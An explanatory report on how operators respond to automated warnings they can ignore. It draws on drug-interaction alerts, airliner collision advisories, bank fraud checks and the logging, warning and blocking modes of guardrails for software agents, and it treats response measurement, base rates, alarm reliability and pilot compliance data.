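# How operators respond to automated warnings they are free to ignore

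## What is a non-blocking warning, and how is a response to it measured?

A non-blocking warning is an automated warning that an operator can ignore. A pilot can fly against a collision alert, a doctor can dismiss a drug alert, and a bank customer can click past a notice that a payment looks like a scam. Developers now build similar checks around software agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools such as a database query or a payment service. Designers of these checks must choose whether to block a risky action or only warn about it, and the case for a warning depends on how operators respond to it.

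A doctor orders simvastatin, which lowers cholesterol, for a patient who already takes amlodipine for high blood pressure. The combination can raise the risk of muscle damage, so the ordering system shows an alert that names the interaction and recommends what to do. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert. She picks "Will monitor as recommended" from a list of reasons, and the order goes through. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined 496 overrides from practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. This pair of drugs accounted for 37 of them, more than any other pair.

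The doctor here is the operator, meaning whoever decides whether the action goes ahead. In other settings the operator is a pilot, an air traffic controller, a fraud analyst, a paying customer or a software agent. An override happens when the operator sees the warning and continues with the original action. The response rate is the share of warnings followed by the action they call for. It means little unless that action and the time allowed for it are defined.

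Overriding a warning is sometimes the right response. A false alarm is a warning raised when the hazard is absent. In a study by Slight and colleagues, for example, a few doctors explained an override by noting that the patient no longer took one of the two drugs. A nuisance alert is correct by its own rule but gives the operator no useful information, as when the patient has taken both drugs for years and the doctor already checks for muscle damage. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), requires manufacturers to design cockpit alerts to minimise the effects of both.

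### From logging to automatic intervention

A check's effect depends on how its designers connect it to the action. At the weakest setting, called shadow mode, the check runs on live cases and records its verdicts but neither shows them to the operator nor enforces them. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes this arrangement for a gateway that sits between software agents and their tools. When an administrator marks a rule as LOG_ONLY, the gateway evaluates every live request against it, but the caller gets the same answer it would get without the rule. The logs also show how many requests the rule would have decided differently if it had been enforced.

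At the next level, the operator can see the verdict but need not deal with it. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examines drug alerts of this kind in the emergency department of a large Seoul hospital. The alert appears as a line of text before the doctor confirms the order, and the doctor can confirm without responding to it. A warning that interrupts is harder to miss. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, announces "Traffic, Traffic" aloud when another aircraft may come into conflict. This interrupts the crew, but they can fly on without answering it.

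The simvastatin alert is stricter, because the doctor cannot place the order without choosing a reason. A hard stop is stricter still. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, define it as an alert that prevents the action altogether or lets the user proceed only when a third party overrides it. The Harvard-affiliated practices also had hard stops. When the system classed an interaction as life-threatening, the doctor had to discontinue the interacting drug before going on.

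At the far end of the range, the machine acts by itself. Most TCAS units have no connection to the autopilot, but IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022) describes an Airbus mode in which the autopilot flies the avoiding manoeuvre. The crew monitors it and must disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand if the autopilot fails to hold the commanded vertical speed. Automatic intervention therefore leaves the operator freer in one respect than a hard stop does, because the pilot can take back control, whereas a doctor at a hard stop cannot proceed without someone else's help.

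Where a check falls on this range is a design choice, not a property of the hazard. Kubernetes, a widely used system that runs programs across many machines, can apply the same rule at three settings, which its manual describes in *Validating Admission Policy*. Suppose the rule allows at most five copies of a program and someone requests six. Under "Audit" the system grants the request and records the breach in a log. Under "Warn" it grants the request and warns whoever made it, and under "Deny" it refuses the request.

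Vendors use these terms less consistently. Several products for supervising software agents have an "observe mode", which usually means logging without blocking. In ShadowAudit's *observe mode rollout*, the software checks and logs every tool call and blocks none. CapFence's *Observe Mode Rollout* tells users to get the same effect by labelling their rules "warn", although these rules only write to an audit database. Conversely, *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) uses "shadow mode" for a trial period in which the gateway blocks nothing but users can see their own usage figures, which might well change how they behave.

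A verdict counts as a warning only if the operator sees it, whatever the rule is called. Someone reading a log of "warnings" from an observe-mode trial could wrongly conclude that operators ignored them, when they were never shown. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) state in *Mind the GAP* that, in their tests of software agents, the agent's instructions, tool descriptions and tool responses were identical in the "Observe" condition and in a condition with no monitoring. The agent therefore had no warning to heed or ignore. PGXN's design note *ADR-003* (2026) describes a separate setting between logging and blocking, called "guide", in which the software converts a denial into advice. Of these three settings, only "guide" produces a non-blocking warning in the sense used here.

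### Clicking is not complying

Requiring a click makes a warning harder to overlook than a passive line of text, but the operator only has to close the window. Slight and colleagues reviewed patients' records and found 121 overrides that they considered acceptable and in which the doctor had chosen "Will monitor as recommended". In 43 of these (35.5%), the doctor had ordered the monitoring test within the period the researchers allowed. Another 98 overrides carried the reason "Other", for which doctors were supposed to type an explanation, but 80 of them had none. These figures come from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so they probably overstate how casually doctors in general treat the warnings, but they still show that a recorded reason is poor evidence of what the doctor did next.

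Logs can also record compliance where there was none. In the Seoul emergency department, some doctors dropped an order after an alert and then prescribed the same thing again, so Park and colleagues counted an identical order for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. The log had classed 182 cases in their sample as not overridden, but the totals they report imply that at least 155 of these were overrides. An earlier study by the same team, based on logs alone, found an override rate of 61.9%, compared with 92.9% in this one. Part of that gap may have other causes, because the later study deliberately chose alerts that doctors often overrode, and the hospital had changed its drug database in between. Neither difference affects the count of 155, which comes from a single sample.

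### Four ways of counting a response

Researchers count responses in at least four ways. They may count any reaction, such as opening the alert's details. They may require the action the warning calls for, or require that action within a set time. Or they may assess whether the operator's decision to follow or ignore the warning was justified.

In a hypothetical example, ten alerts each advise a prescriber to halve a dose because the patient's kidneys may be failing. The pharmacy sends the drug out after thirty minutes. Four of the patients have failing kidneys and the other six alerts are false alarms, so the positive predictive value (the share of warnings that are true) is 40%. A decision counts as justified here if the dose on order at thirty minutes suits the patient.

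| Alert | Kidneys failing? | What the prescriber does | Any reaction | Correct action | Correct action in time | Justified decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Halves the dose after 5 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Halves the dose after 20 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Halves the dose after 3 hours | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | Opens the details, keeps the dose | Yes | No | No | No |
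| 5 | No | Halves the dose after 10 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6 | No | Opens the details, keeps the dose | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 7 | No | Opens the details, keeps the dose | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 8 | No | Phones the pharmacist, keeps the dose | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 9 | No | Signs at once | No | No | No | Yes |
| 10 | No | Signs at once | No | No | No | Yes |
| Rate | | | 80% | 40% | 30% | 70% |

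The prescribers' behaviour is the same in every column, yet the rate ranges from 30% to 80%. By the stricter of the two action counts, the response to alert 5 is exemplary, but the patient leaves with half the drug he needed.

Counting any reaction is easy and shows that the operator noticed something, but it can give credit for doing the opposite of what the warning called for. The TCAS resolution advisory, a stronger alert than the traffic announcement, instructs the pilot to climb, descend or level off. A pilot who climbs when the advisory is to descend has reacted, but IATA and EUROCONTROL classify that response as "opposite". They use another category, "excessive", for pilots who manoeuvre the right way but too hard.

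Time limits depend on the hazard. Slight and colleagues allowed three days for a test after an override involving methotrexate and twelve weeks for the muscle-enzyme test relevant to simvastatin. A pilot has five seconds to begin responding to a first resolution advisory, and should then change vertical speed with an acceleration of 0.25 g. Even this precise standard leaves room for dispute. If an aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute when the advisory calls for a descent at the same rate, its vertical speed must change by 50 feet per second. At 0.25 g, or about 8 feet per second squared, that takes a little over six seconds. With the five seconds' reaction time, a textbook response takes about eleven seconds. EUROCONTROL's study of European flights covered advisories lasting more than eight seconds, so some could have ended before a pilot who responded correctly had reached the required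 rate.

IATA and EUROCONTROL therefore offer two scoring methods. Method A checks whether the aircraft reached the required vertical rate, within a margin, and would mark the pilot in this example as not following the advisory if it ended at nine seconds. Method B allows for the reaction time and the expected acceleration, and would count the same manoeuvre as following the advisory. Method B also has a "weak response" category for a pilot who manoeuvres in the right direction but not enough. A pilot compliance figure is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

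Counting justified overrides comes closest to measuring what a hospital wants to know, but it takes the most work, since someone has to read the patient's record, and it requires more judgement. Slight and colleagues classed 338 of their 496 overrides (68.2%) as appropriate, mainly according to how dangerous the drug pair was. The records supported the doctor's stated reason in only 214 of those 338 cases. If an override counts as justified only when the doctor also followed through, the share falls to 43%.

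Reviewers may not agree with one another either. The usual measure of agreement, kappa, is 0 when two reviewers agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Slight and colleagues reached 0.84 when they checked charts against written criteria, such as whether a doctor had ordered a given test within a set number of weeks. Park and colleagues judged more broadly whether the doctor's response suited the patient, and reached 0.28 before settling their differences by discussion.

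A high rate of appropriate responses is also hard to interpret when most alerts are irrelevant. Park and colleagues judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate, but they also judged 354 of the 382 alerts irrelevant to the patient. If the original order was right in all 354 cases, a doctor who never looked at an alert would have scored 92.7%. Similarly, for alerts 9 and 10 in the table, the prescriber may have known the patient well, or may have stopped reading alerts altogether, a habit researchers call alert fatigue. A high rate of justified decisions is consistent with either explanation. The 28 relevant alerts are more informative, and the doctors responded appropriately to 13 of them.

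### When the operator has a duty to respond

The fair way to count responses depends partly on whether the operator has a duty to follow the warning. In most cockpits nothing forces pilots to follow a resolution advisory, but the rules require them to, even if an air traffic controller has instructed otherwise, unless the manoeuvre would endanger the aircraft. One reason is that when both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend, and a pilot who follows his own judgement instead removes part of the other crew's protection. Whether the pilot took the correct action in time is therefore a reasonable default measure. IATA and EUROCONTROL advise airlines to follow up poor responses with a debriefing and, where necessary, more training.

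A prescriber, unlike a pilot, is not obliged to comply with the warning. Overriding it is one of two legitimate choices on the screen, and she may know things about the patient that the rule does not cover. An override rate of 60% would be alarming among pilots, but among prescribers it could reflect sound judgement or serious neglect, and we cannot tell which from the rate alone. Comparing compliance rates between the two professions would mostly measure the difference in their duties.

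A stall, wind-shear or ground-proximity warning takes precedence over a pilot's duty to follow a resolution advisory. EUROCONTROL used surveillance recordings, which show how an aircraft moved but not whether a stall warning was sounding, so some responses it scored as failures may have been correct.

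## Why would a competent operator ignore a warning?

A competent operator may ignore a warning because most warnings of its kind are false, and acting on all of them would do more harm than good. When a hazard is rare, even an accurate check raises mostly false alarms. Operators also ignore warnings because they are busy, have stopped noticing them, or already know about the hazard. The override looks the same in a log whatever the reason. Laboratory experiments help separate these causes because the experimenter knows which warnings are true and can change one condition at a time.

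### Why most warnings about rare hazards are false

Signal detection theory describes how well a check separates hazardous cases from safe ones when the evidence is imperfect. The check scores each case and warns when the score passes a threshold. A warning about a hazardous case is a hit, silence about a hazardous case is a miss, and silence about a safe case is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of hazardous cases that trigger a warning, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that do.

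Lowering the warning threshold catches more hazards but raises more false alarms. It does not improve the check's sensitivity (d′), which is its ability to tell hazardous cases from safe ones. Sensitivity is measured as the distance between the average scores of hazardous and safe cases, in standard deviations. Designers typically set the threshold low because they assume that a miss does more harm than a false alarm, as Wickens and Colcombe (2007) note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*.

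Suppose a bank screens 1,000,000 payments, of which 0.1% are fraudulent. Its check flags 90% of the fraudulent payments and 2% of the legitimate ones.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,880 | 979,120 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 20,880 warnings are true, so the positive predictive value is 4.3%. The check flags only 2% of honest payments, but there are 999 honest payments for every fraudulent one. An analyst would work through about 23 warnings for each real fraud, and roughly one analyst in nine would find no fraud in the first 50. That analyst could reasonably conclude that the check does not work, although it catches 90% of frauds.

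To raise the positive predictive value to 50% without losing any hits, the bank would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.09%, which would take a much more sensitive check. If the bank instead reached 50% by raising the threshold on the existing check, the hit rate would fall from 90% to about 52%, assuming the scores follow the bell curves of the standard model.

A check that works well in one setting can be a nuisance in another where the hazard is rarer. In the experiments reported in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) varied only how often the hazard occurred. Their simulated alarm always had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. Its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that were correct, ranged from 10% to 90%, which implies base rates from about 5% to 82%.

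### When acting on a warning pays

Whether a low positive predictive value justifies ignoring a warning depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the positive predictive value, *C* the cost of acting on a false warning, and *L* the net saving from acting on a true one. An operator who acts on every warning saves *pL* per warning on average and loses (1 − *p*)*C*. Acting is better than ignoring when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

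At the bank, *C* might be the cost of delaying an honest payment. If stopping a fraud saves ten times that cost (*L* = 10*C*), the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. The positive predictive value is only 4.3%, so the analyst is right to ignore the warnings. Acting on all of them would save 9,000*C* and cost 19,980*C*. If stopping a fraud saves 100 times the cost of a delay (*L* = 100*C*), the threshold drops to about 1%. Ignoring the warnings is then a mistake, because acting on them would save 90,000*C* for the same cost. The two choices break even when *L* is about 22 times *C*.

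Ignoring a warning may also have different consequences for the operator than for the organisation, and so may acting on it. An analyst who has to answer for delayed payments but not for stolen money has a higher *C* and a lower *L* than the bank does. She may ignore warnings that the bank would want her to follow, even if both estimate the probability of fraud correctly.

The formula covers only acting on a warning or ignoring it, but the operator can often check first. If a check costs *K* and always reveals the truth, checking is better than ignoring when *pL* exceeds *K*, and better than acting at once when (1 − *p*)*C* exceeds *K*. With *L* = 10*C* and a positive predictive value of 4.3%, checking is the best choice if it costs less than 0.43*C*. If a phone call to the customer costs a tenth as much as delaying an honest payment, the analyst should phone about every warning, even though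 ignoring the warning would be better than delaying the payment without checking.

Some organisations decide in advance how operators must respond. Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring operators to respond every time when they cannot check an alarm and a miss would be far worse than a false alarm. They cite the rule that pilots follow TCAS, a collision-avoidance system, as an example. They also see no real need for a human decision when operators cannot check alarms and most alarms are true, because people act on nearly all such alarms anyway.

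### Response rates that follow reliability

An operator who applied the formula would act on every warning of a given kind or on none. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding hand-eye task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the expected share of true alarms, a habit called probability matching. Only the remaining 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or to none.

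Probability matching reduces accuracy when the operator cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, someone who acts on all of them is right 75% of the time. Someone who matches, acting on a random 75% of them, is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* reports that people match even when they have money at stake and there is no pattern to discover. Many of the matchers rated the all-or-none strategy as better after hearing it described, which suggests that matching is a first intuition rather than a considered policy.

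An average response rate can also look like matching even when few individuals match. Manzey and colleagues asked 56 students to run a simulated chemical plant, where they ordered supplies by mental arithmetic while an alarm flagged faulty containers. The students could not inspect the containers themselves. They gained two points for each correct decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one, so the threshold for acting was a 50% chance that the container was faulty. The experimenters let them practise on 100 containers and then told them exactly how reliable the alarm was.

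The average response rate rose with the alarm's reliability, and in the groups where at most half the alarms were true it looked like nearly perfect matching, but individual students behaved differently. Of the 35 students in those groups, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to practically all. Among the 21 students whose alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time, 16 responded to nearly every one. Overall, 35 of the 56 students used an all-or-none strategy, a far larger share than Bliss and colleagues had found. The students who mixed their responses tended to respond more often than matching would predict. For example, they responded to 66% of the alarms when half were true.

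Being able to check an alarm may explain part of the difference between the two results. Bliss later reviewed his own studies and found that up to 52% of participants used an all-or-none strategy when they could not check an alarm, but at most 12% did when they could, according to a summary by Manzey and colleagues.

Field records have the same ambiguity. A response rate of 40% could mean that every operator acts on 40% of the warnings, or that 40% of the operators act on all of them and the rest act on none. An organisation would need each operator's record to tell which is happening, and the two cases may need different remedies.

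### Compliance and reliance

A warning system also affects what operators do when it is silent. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes compliance (acting when the system warns) from reliance (carrying on without checking when it is silent). He had suggested the distinction three years earlier in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, after an experiment in which people used warning information poorly whether or not it was valid.

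In principle, compliance should depend only on the positive predictive value, and reliance only on the negative predictive value, the share of silences that are correct. At the bank, 99.99% of silences are correct. An analyst there could sensibly doubt each warning and still trust the check when it raises no warning.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether people treat compliance and reliance separately. They asked 32 students to hold a drifting ball on target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but sounded falsely in 32 of the 40 safe trials. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely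 but missed 32 of the failures. The experimenters told the students which kind of error to expect.

| Alarm | Average response time in trials with a true alarm | Accuracy in detecting failures (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 s (comparable trials) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| 32 false alarms | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| 32 misses | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

False alarms made students about four times slower to respond to true alarms, though they still accepted 93% of the true ones. The cry-wolf effect therefore appeared as a delay rather than outright neglect. Dixon and colleagues infer that the students read the gauge before responding.

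The false alarms reduced reliance as well. This alarm never missed a failure, so its silence meant that the gauge was safe and the students could have given the joystick their full attention. Yet during these silences they steered worse than the group with the perfect alarm. Misses also reduced reliance, but students whose alarm missed failures responded to a true alarm as quickly as those with a perfect one. An earlier eye-tracking study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, offered similar evidence. Frequent false alarms drew participants' gaze towards the instruments, although the study was too small to settle the question.

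False alarms may damage operators' trust in a whole warning system, but not simply because they are more noticeable than misses. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) reports an experiment that made both errors equally visible. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat", and they learned after each image whether their answer was correct. In two of the groups, green cues were correct 90% of the time. Students relied on these green cues when 95% of the red cues were also correct, but showed no reliance on them when only 75% were. The accuracy of the green cues had no measurable effect on compliance with the red ones.

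False alarms can make operators rely less on a system's silence, but they do not always do so, and it is not clear when they will. In a version of the chemical-plant experiment in which students could inspect the containers, Manzey and colleagues found that the group with the worst alarms, 90% of them false, relied on the system's silence the most. Those students inspected practically none of the containers that the system had passed. The group with the next-worst alarms inspected about 40% of them, but its system was also slightly less reliable when silent (93% correct, compared with 98%). The number of false alarms does not explain the conflict with Dixon and colleagues' result, because the students with the worst alarms in each experiment faced about 40 false alarms per 100 cases.

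Operators can perform better with an alert that gives more false alarms if it also has fewer misses. Wickens and Colcombe ran two experiments with 12 student pilots each. The pilots steered with a joystick while a cockpit display showed a new aircraft every ten seconds, and an imperfect alert was meant to warn them of any that would pass within three miles. In the first experiment, the simplest version of the alert made ten misses and ten false alarms. In the second, the researchers lowered the threshold, and it made four misses and 16 false alarms.

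The pilots with more false alarms were not significantly slower overall, although they took about a second longer in some conditions. They steered more accurately, which the researchers attribute to greater reliance on the alert. Because it missed fewer conflicts, the pilots could spend less time watching the display. They were also much better at telling conflicts from safe passes (d′ of 3.38, compared with 1.89). The researchers could not fully explain this improvement, and the comparison is between different pilots in separate experiments. A three-level alert, with an extra signal for borderline cases, had no general benefit.

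About half the aircraft in these experiments were on a conflict course, and about 70% of the alerts were true even at the lower threshold. The results support a low alert threshold when hazards are common. Wickens and Colcombe caution against extending the results to rare hazards, where well under half the alerts may be true and the cry-wolf effect could be stronger.

### Four causes of the same override

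A competent operator may override a warning for several reasons, each of which leads to different predictions. She may rationally discount it because its positive predictive value is too low for the stakes. She may be habituated, so that repetition has dulled her reaction regardless of the warning's value. She may be too overloaded to deal with it. Or she may know enough about the hazard to tell that the warning is false or that she has already dealt with the problem.

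| Cause | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rational discount | Operators respond more once they learn that the warnings have become more accurate or a miss more costly | Their responses stay the same after such a change |
| Habituation | Responses decline with repetition while accuracy, stakes and workload stay constant, and recover when the warning looks or sounds different | Operators who have seen few warnings ignore them just as often |
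| Overload | The same operator responds less in busy periods than in quiet ones | The response rate does not vary with workload |
| Prior knowledge | Operators override false or redundant warnings more often than useful ones | They override both at the same rate |

Prior knowledge is the easiest reason to isolate if someone later establishes which warnings were true. Suppose 20 of 100 warnings are true and operators override 80. If they are reacting only to the warning's general reputation, they should override about 16 of the 20 true ones. If they know something about each case, they might override only two. Redundant warnings need a different check, because a doctor who has already ordered the right blood test can safely override a true warning. Her record should show that she ordered the test before the alert appeared.

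Discounting and habituation are harder to separate, because a check with more false alarms usually produces more warnings overall. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the alarm prone to false alarms sounded 72 times in 80 trials, and the perfect alarm sounded 40 times. The slower responses could be due to the lower accuracy, the greater number of warnings, or both.

The chemical-plant experiments happen to break this link. Manzey and colleagues changed the base rate but not the alarm, so the alarm with a positive predictive value of 10% sounded about 42 times per 100 containers and the one with 90% about 73 times. When students could not check, those who heard the fewest alarms ignored the most. The differences between the groups also widened with practice, as expected if students were learning how reliable the alarm was. Repetition alone would have reduced responses in every group. However,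 the sessions lasted under half an hour, so they cannot rule out the slower decline that hospital researchers try to measure as alert fatigue.

The same experiments show that workload matters. Eighty students could take about eight seconds away from their other task to inspect a container before deciding. When only 10% of the alarms were true, they inspected nearly every flagged container and made the right decision 98% of the time. None of them ignored more than 90% of the alarms. Lengthening the inspection to about 14 seconds for 60 other students made only a small difference.

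Adding a third task had a larger effect. In another group of 60, three of the 12 students whose alarms were true 10% of the time ignored more than 90% of them. Those whose alarms were true 70% of the time more often acted without inspecting the container. Busy students seem to have stopped checking individual cases and relied on how accurate the alarm was in general.

Overload can therefore make it rational to discount a warning. When an operator is busy, each check takes time from something else, so *K* rises and checking may no longer be worthwhile. An organisation could respond by reducing her other work or making checks quicker, without changing the warning. Even at moderate workloads, checking reduces how much other work gets done. In the three groups where at most half the alarms were true, students who could inspect the containers completed about 61 supply orders on average, compared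 with about 75 for those who could not.

### Following a wrong warning

Operators can also trust a warning system too much. Automation bias is the tendency to go along with an automated system instead of checking the evidence oneself. It can lead an operator to act on a false alarm, or to ignore a hazard because the system has given no warning. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes apparent over-reliance on automation as a recognised source of bad outcomes in many uses of computer support.

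In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, for example, students whose alarm often sounded falsely accepted 35% of its false alarms, although they could see the gauge and knew that false alarms would occur. That figure alone does not prove automation bias, because the gauge was hard to read and students without an alarm made mistakes too. Students with this alarm were also worse at detecting failures than those with no alarm (d′ of 2.04, compared with 3.03), which is stronger evidence, although distraction by the constant alarms may account for some of the gap and the groups were small. The same students were the slowest to respond to true alarms, so distrusting an alarm does not protect people from following it when it is wrong.

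People can be more likely to act on a false alarm when the alarm system is more accurate. When Manzey and colleagues let students inspect the containers, students whose alarms were true 70% of the time judged 82% of the containers correctly, compared with 98% for students whose alarms were true 10% of the time. The students with the more accurate alarm had less reason to inspect each container, so they acted on more of its false alarms.

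The students were also more willing to risk acting on a false alarm than to risk a miss, although both mistakes lost them the same number of points. Playing the part of chemical-plant operators may have made a miss seem worse. Manzey and colleagues suggest another possibility, that people find a mistake easier to accept when they make it by following the machine.

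## Do pilots and air traffic controllers act on safety alerts?

Pilots usually act on a resolution advisory, but often too weakly or too late. European radar recordings suggest that about one crew in ten does nothing or manoeuvres the wrong way, and another three in ten manoeuvre the right way but not enough. Air traffic controllers leave a larger share of their alerts unanswered, but the evidence suggests that most of those alerts do not matter.

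### How a resolution advisory arises

TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio about once a second. It uses the replies to estimate each aircraft's distance, altitude and closing speed, then divides distance by closing speed to get a rough time to the closest approach. TCAS issues an advisory when that time drops below a threshold (about 35 seconds at cruising altitude, less near the ground) and the two aircraft are on course to pass too close vertically. It works out whether a climb or a descent would leave more room, and advises the gentlest manoeuvre that leaves enough.

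The crew hears an instruction such as "Climb, climb". On many aircraft, a red band on the vertical speed indicator marks the rates to avoid and a green band marks the rate to fly. The standard allows the pilot five seconds to start responding to a first advisory and 2.5 seconds for any later one. Reaching the usual 1,500 feet per minute from level flight takes another 3.1 seconds at the expected 0.25 g, so a standard response to a first advisory takes about eight seconds. TCAS rechecks the situation every second and may strengthen the advisory, reverse it or, once there is enough room, weaken it.

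The most common TCAS advisory in Europe is to level off, which the crew was often about to do anyway. Suppose an airliner is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute and has 500 feet, or 15 seconds, left before it levels off 1,000 feet below another aircraft. TCAS does not receive the altitude the controller has assigned, so it projects the climb forward. In 35 seconds the airliner would gain almost 1,200 feet and pass about 330 feet below the other aircraft, so TCAS issues an advisory to level off at once. *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) describes this as common in congested European airspace, even when controllers have separated the aircraft correctly. The advisory is then a nuisance alert, but it is useful if the crew is about to climb through the assigned level by mistake.

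Nuisance advisories also occur around US airports. In some busy terminal airspace, a light aircraft flying visually may legally pass 500 feet above or below an airliner, close enough to set off an advisory. Aircraft on parallel approaches can also set off advisories while their pilots have each other in sight. According to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) (RA stands for resolution advisory), a large European short-haul airline recorded one advisory every 6,500 flight hours, while IATA, the airlines' association, recorded one every 5,500. The number of advisories on approach in the US may explain part of the difference.

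At these rates, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive an advisory about once every eight or nine years. Repetition is therefore very unlikely to have dulled pilots' reactions to advisories the way it might dull a doctor's reactions to drug alerts. Pilots could still distrust advisories because of what colleagues tell them, or because they hear many more of the weaker traffic announcements.

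### What European radar recorded

The largest public record of pilots' responses comes from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) uses 12 months of radar data from the crowded airspace over western and central Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours and over a million encounters in which two aircraft came near each other. When TCAS issues an advisory, the aircraft's transponder reports it to radar stations on the ground, so the researchers could match each advisory to what the aircraft did next.

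The researchers found 1,084 encounters with at least one advisory. In 84% of them, only one of the two aircraft received an advisory. The researchers left out advisories that lasted less than eight seconds, because the pilot may have had no chance to respond. That left 1,176 first advisories, of which 759 (65%) told the crew to level off. Another 144 warned crews against certain vertical speeds, but the researchers could not score these because the radar messages do not include those speeds.

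Eight seconds after the advisory, 391 of the remaining 1,032 crews (37.9%) were following it according to Method A, which checks only whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed. The published figures for Method B, which also allows for the time a pilot needs to reach that speed, are 55.0% following the advisory and another 31.4% responding weakly.

The two headline figures cover slightly different sets of advisories. The Method B figure is based on 894 advisories and leaves out 135 level-off advisories that appear elsewhere in the study. Adding up the separate results for European and other aircraft gives a fairer comparison, because both methods then cover the same 1,029 advisories.

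| Response after 8 seconds | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 388 (37.7%) | 561 (54.5%) |
| Too weak | 247 (24.0%) | 318 (30.9%) |
| No response | No separate category | 94 (9.1%) |
| Opposite | 348 (33.8%) | 10 (1.0%) |
| Excessive | 46 (4.5%) | 46 (4.5%) |

The methods differ most in how many crews they count as flying the wrong way. Method A is based only on which way the aircraft is moving at eight seconds. Method B counts a response as opposite only if the vertical speed has changed in the wrong direction since the advisory began.

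Method A can score a correct response as an opposite one. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS issues a level-off advisory, and the pilot starts to respond after exactly five seconds, at exactly 0.25 g. Three seconds after that, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute. Method A can count this as an opposite response, although the aircraft will be level in another second and a half. Of the 348 responses that Method A scored as opposite, 315 were to level-off advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski examined the opposite responses and found that in most of them the crew did comply, but later than the method allowed. They suspect that Method A overcounts opposite responses, but would want data recorded on board the aircraft to confirm it.

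By Method A, the share of advisories followed was higher when crews had more time to respond. Among advisories that lasted at least 12 seconds, crews were following 55.1% at the 12-second mark, close to the 53.7% found by Method B. This comparison excludes flights whose advisories ended sooner, so the group of crews changes. Still, the improvement came almost entirely from level-off advisories, as expected if Method A counted crews as not complying while they were still slowing their climb or descent.

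Method B is the fairer test of what a pilot could have done, but nearly half the crews still failed it. Drozdowski and Michalski point out that a radar station may receive notice of an advisory up to three seconds late. Some pilots therefore had as long as 11 seconds to respond before the eight-second check, which makes the failures harder to excuse.

Airline crews responded to advisories more often than other crews. By Method B, they followed 59% of advisories and did not respond to 6%. Crews of business aircraft followed 40% and did not respond to 16%. In the small group of military and other flights, 14 of 46 crews did not respond. The researchers found no clear difference between Airbus and Boeing aircraft.

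On a few flights, TCAS cannot give the crew an advisory to follow. In a 14-day sample of about 122,000 airline flights, 0.6% flew for at least five minutes above 10,000 feet with TCAS set to announce traffic without giving advisories, and another 1.4% had no working TCAS. Pilots sometimes choose this setting during parallel approaches to avoid unwanted advisories, but those approaches happen at lower altitudes. Michalski and Drozdowski believe that most of the crews using it above 10,000 feet had selected it by mistake.

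### Why climb and descend advisories fare worst

Crews followed far fewer advisories to climb or descend than advisories to level off, which require less of a crew. Michalski and Drozdowski conclude that compliance with climb and descend advisories never exceeded 33%, whichever method they used and whether they checked at 8, 12 or 16 seconds. One of their results is slightly higher, at 41 of 122 descend advisories (33.6%), so "about a third at best" is more accurate. They did not investigate why compliance was low, but their data rule out some explanations.

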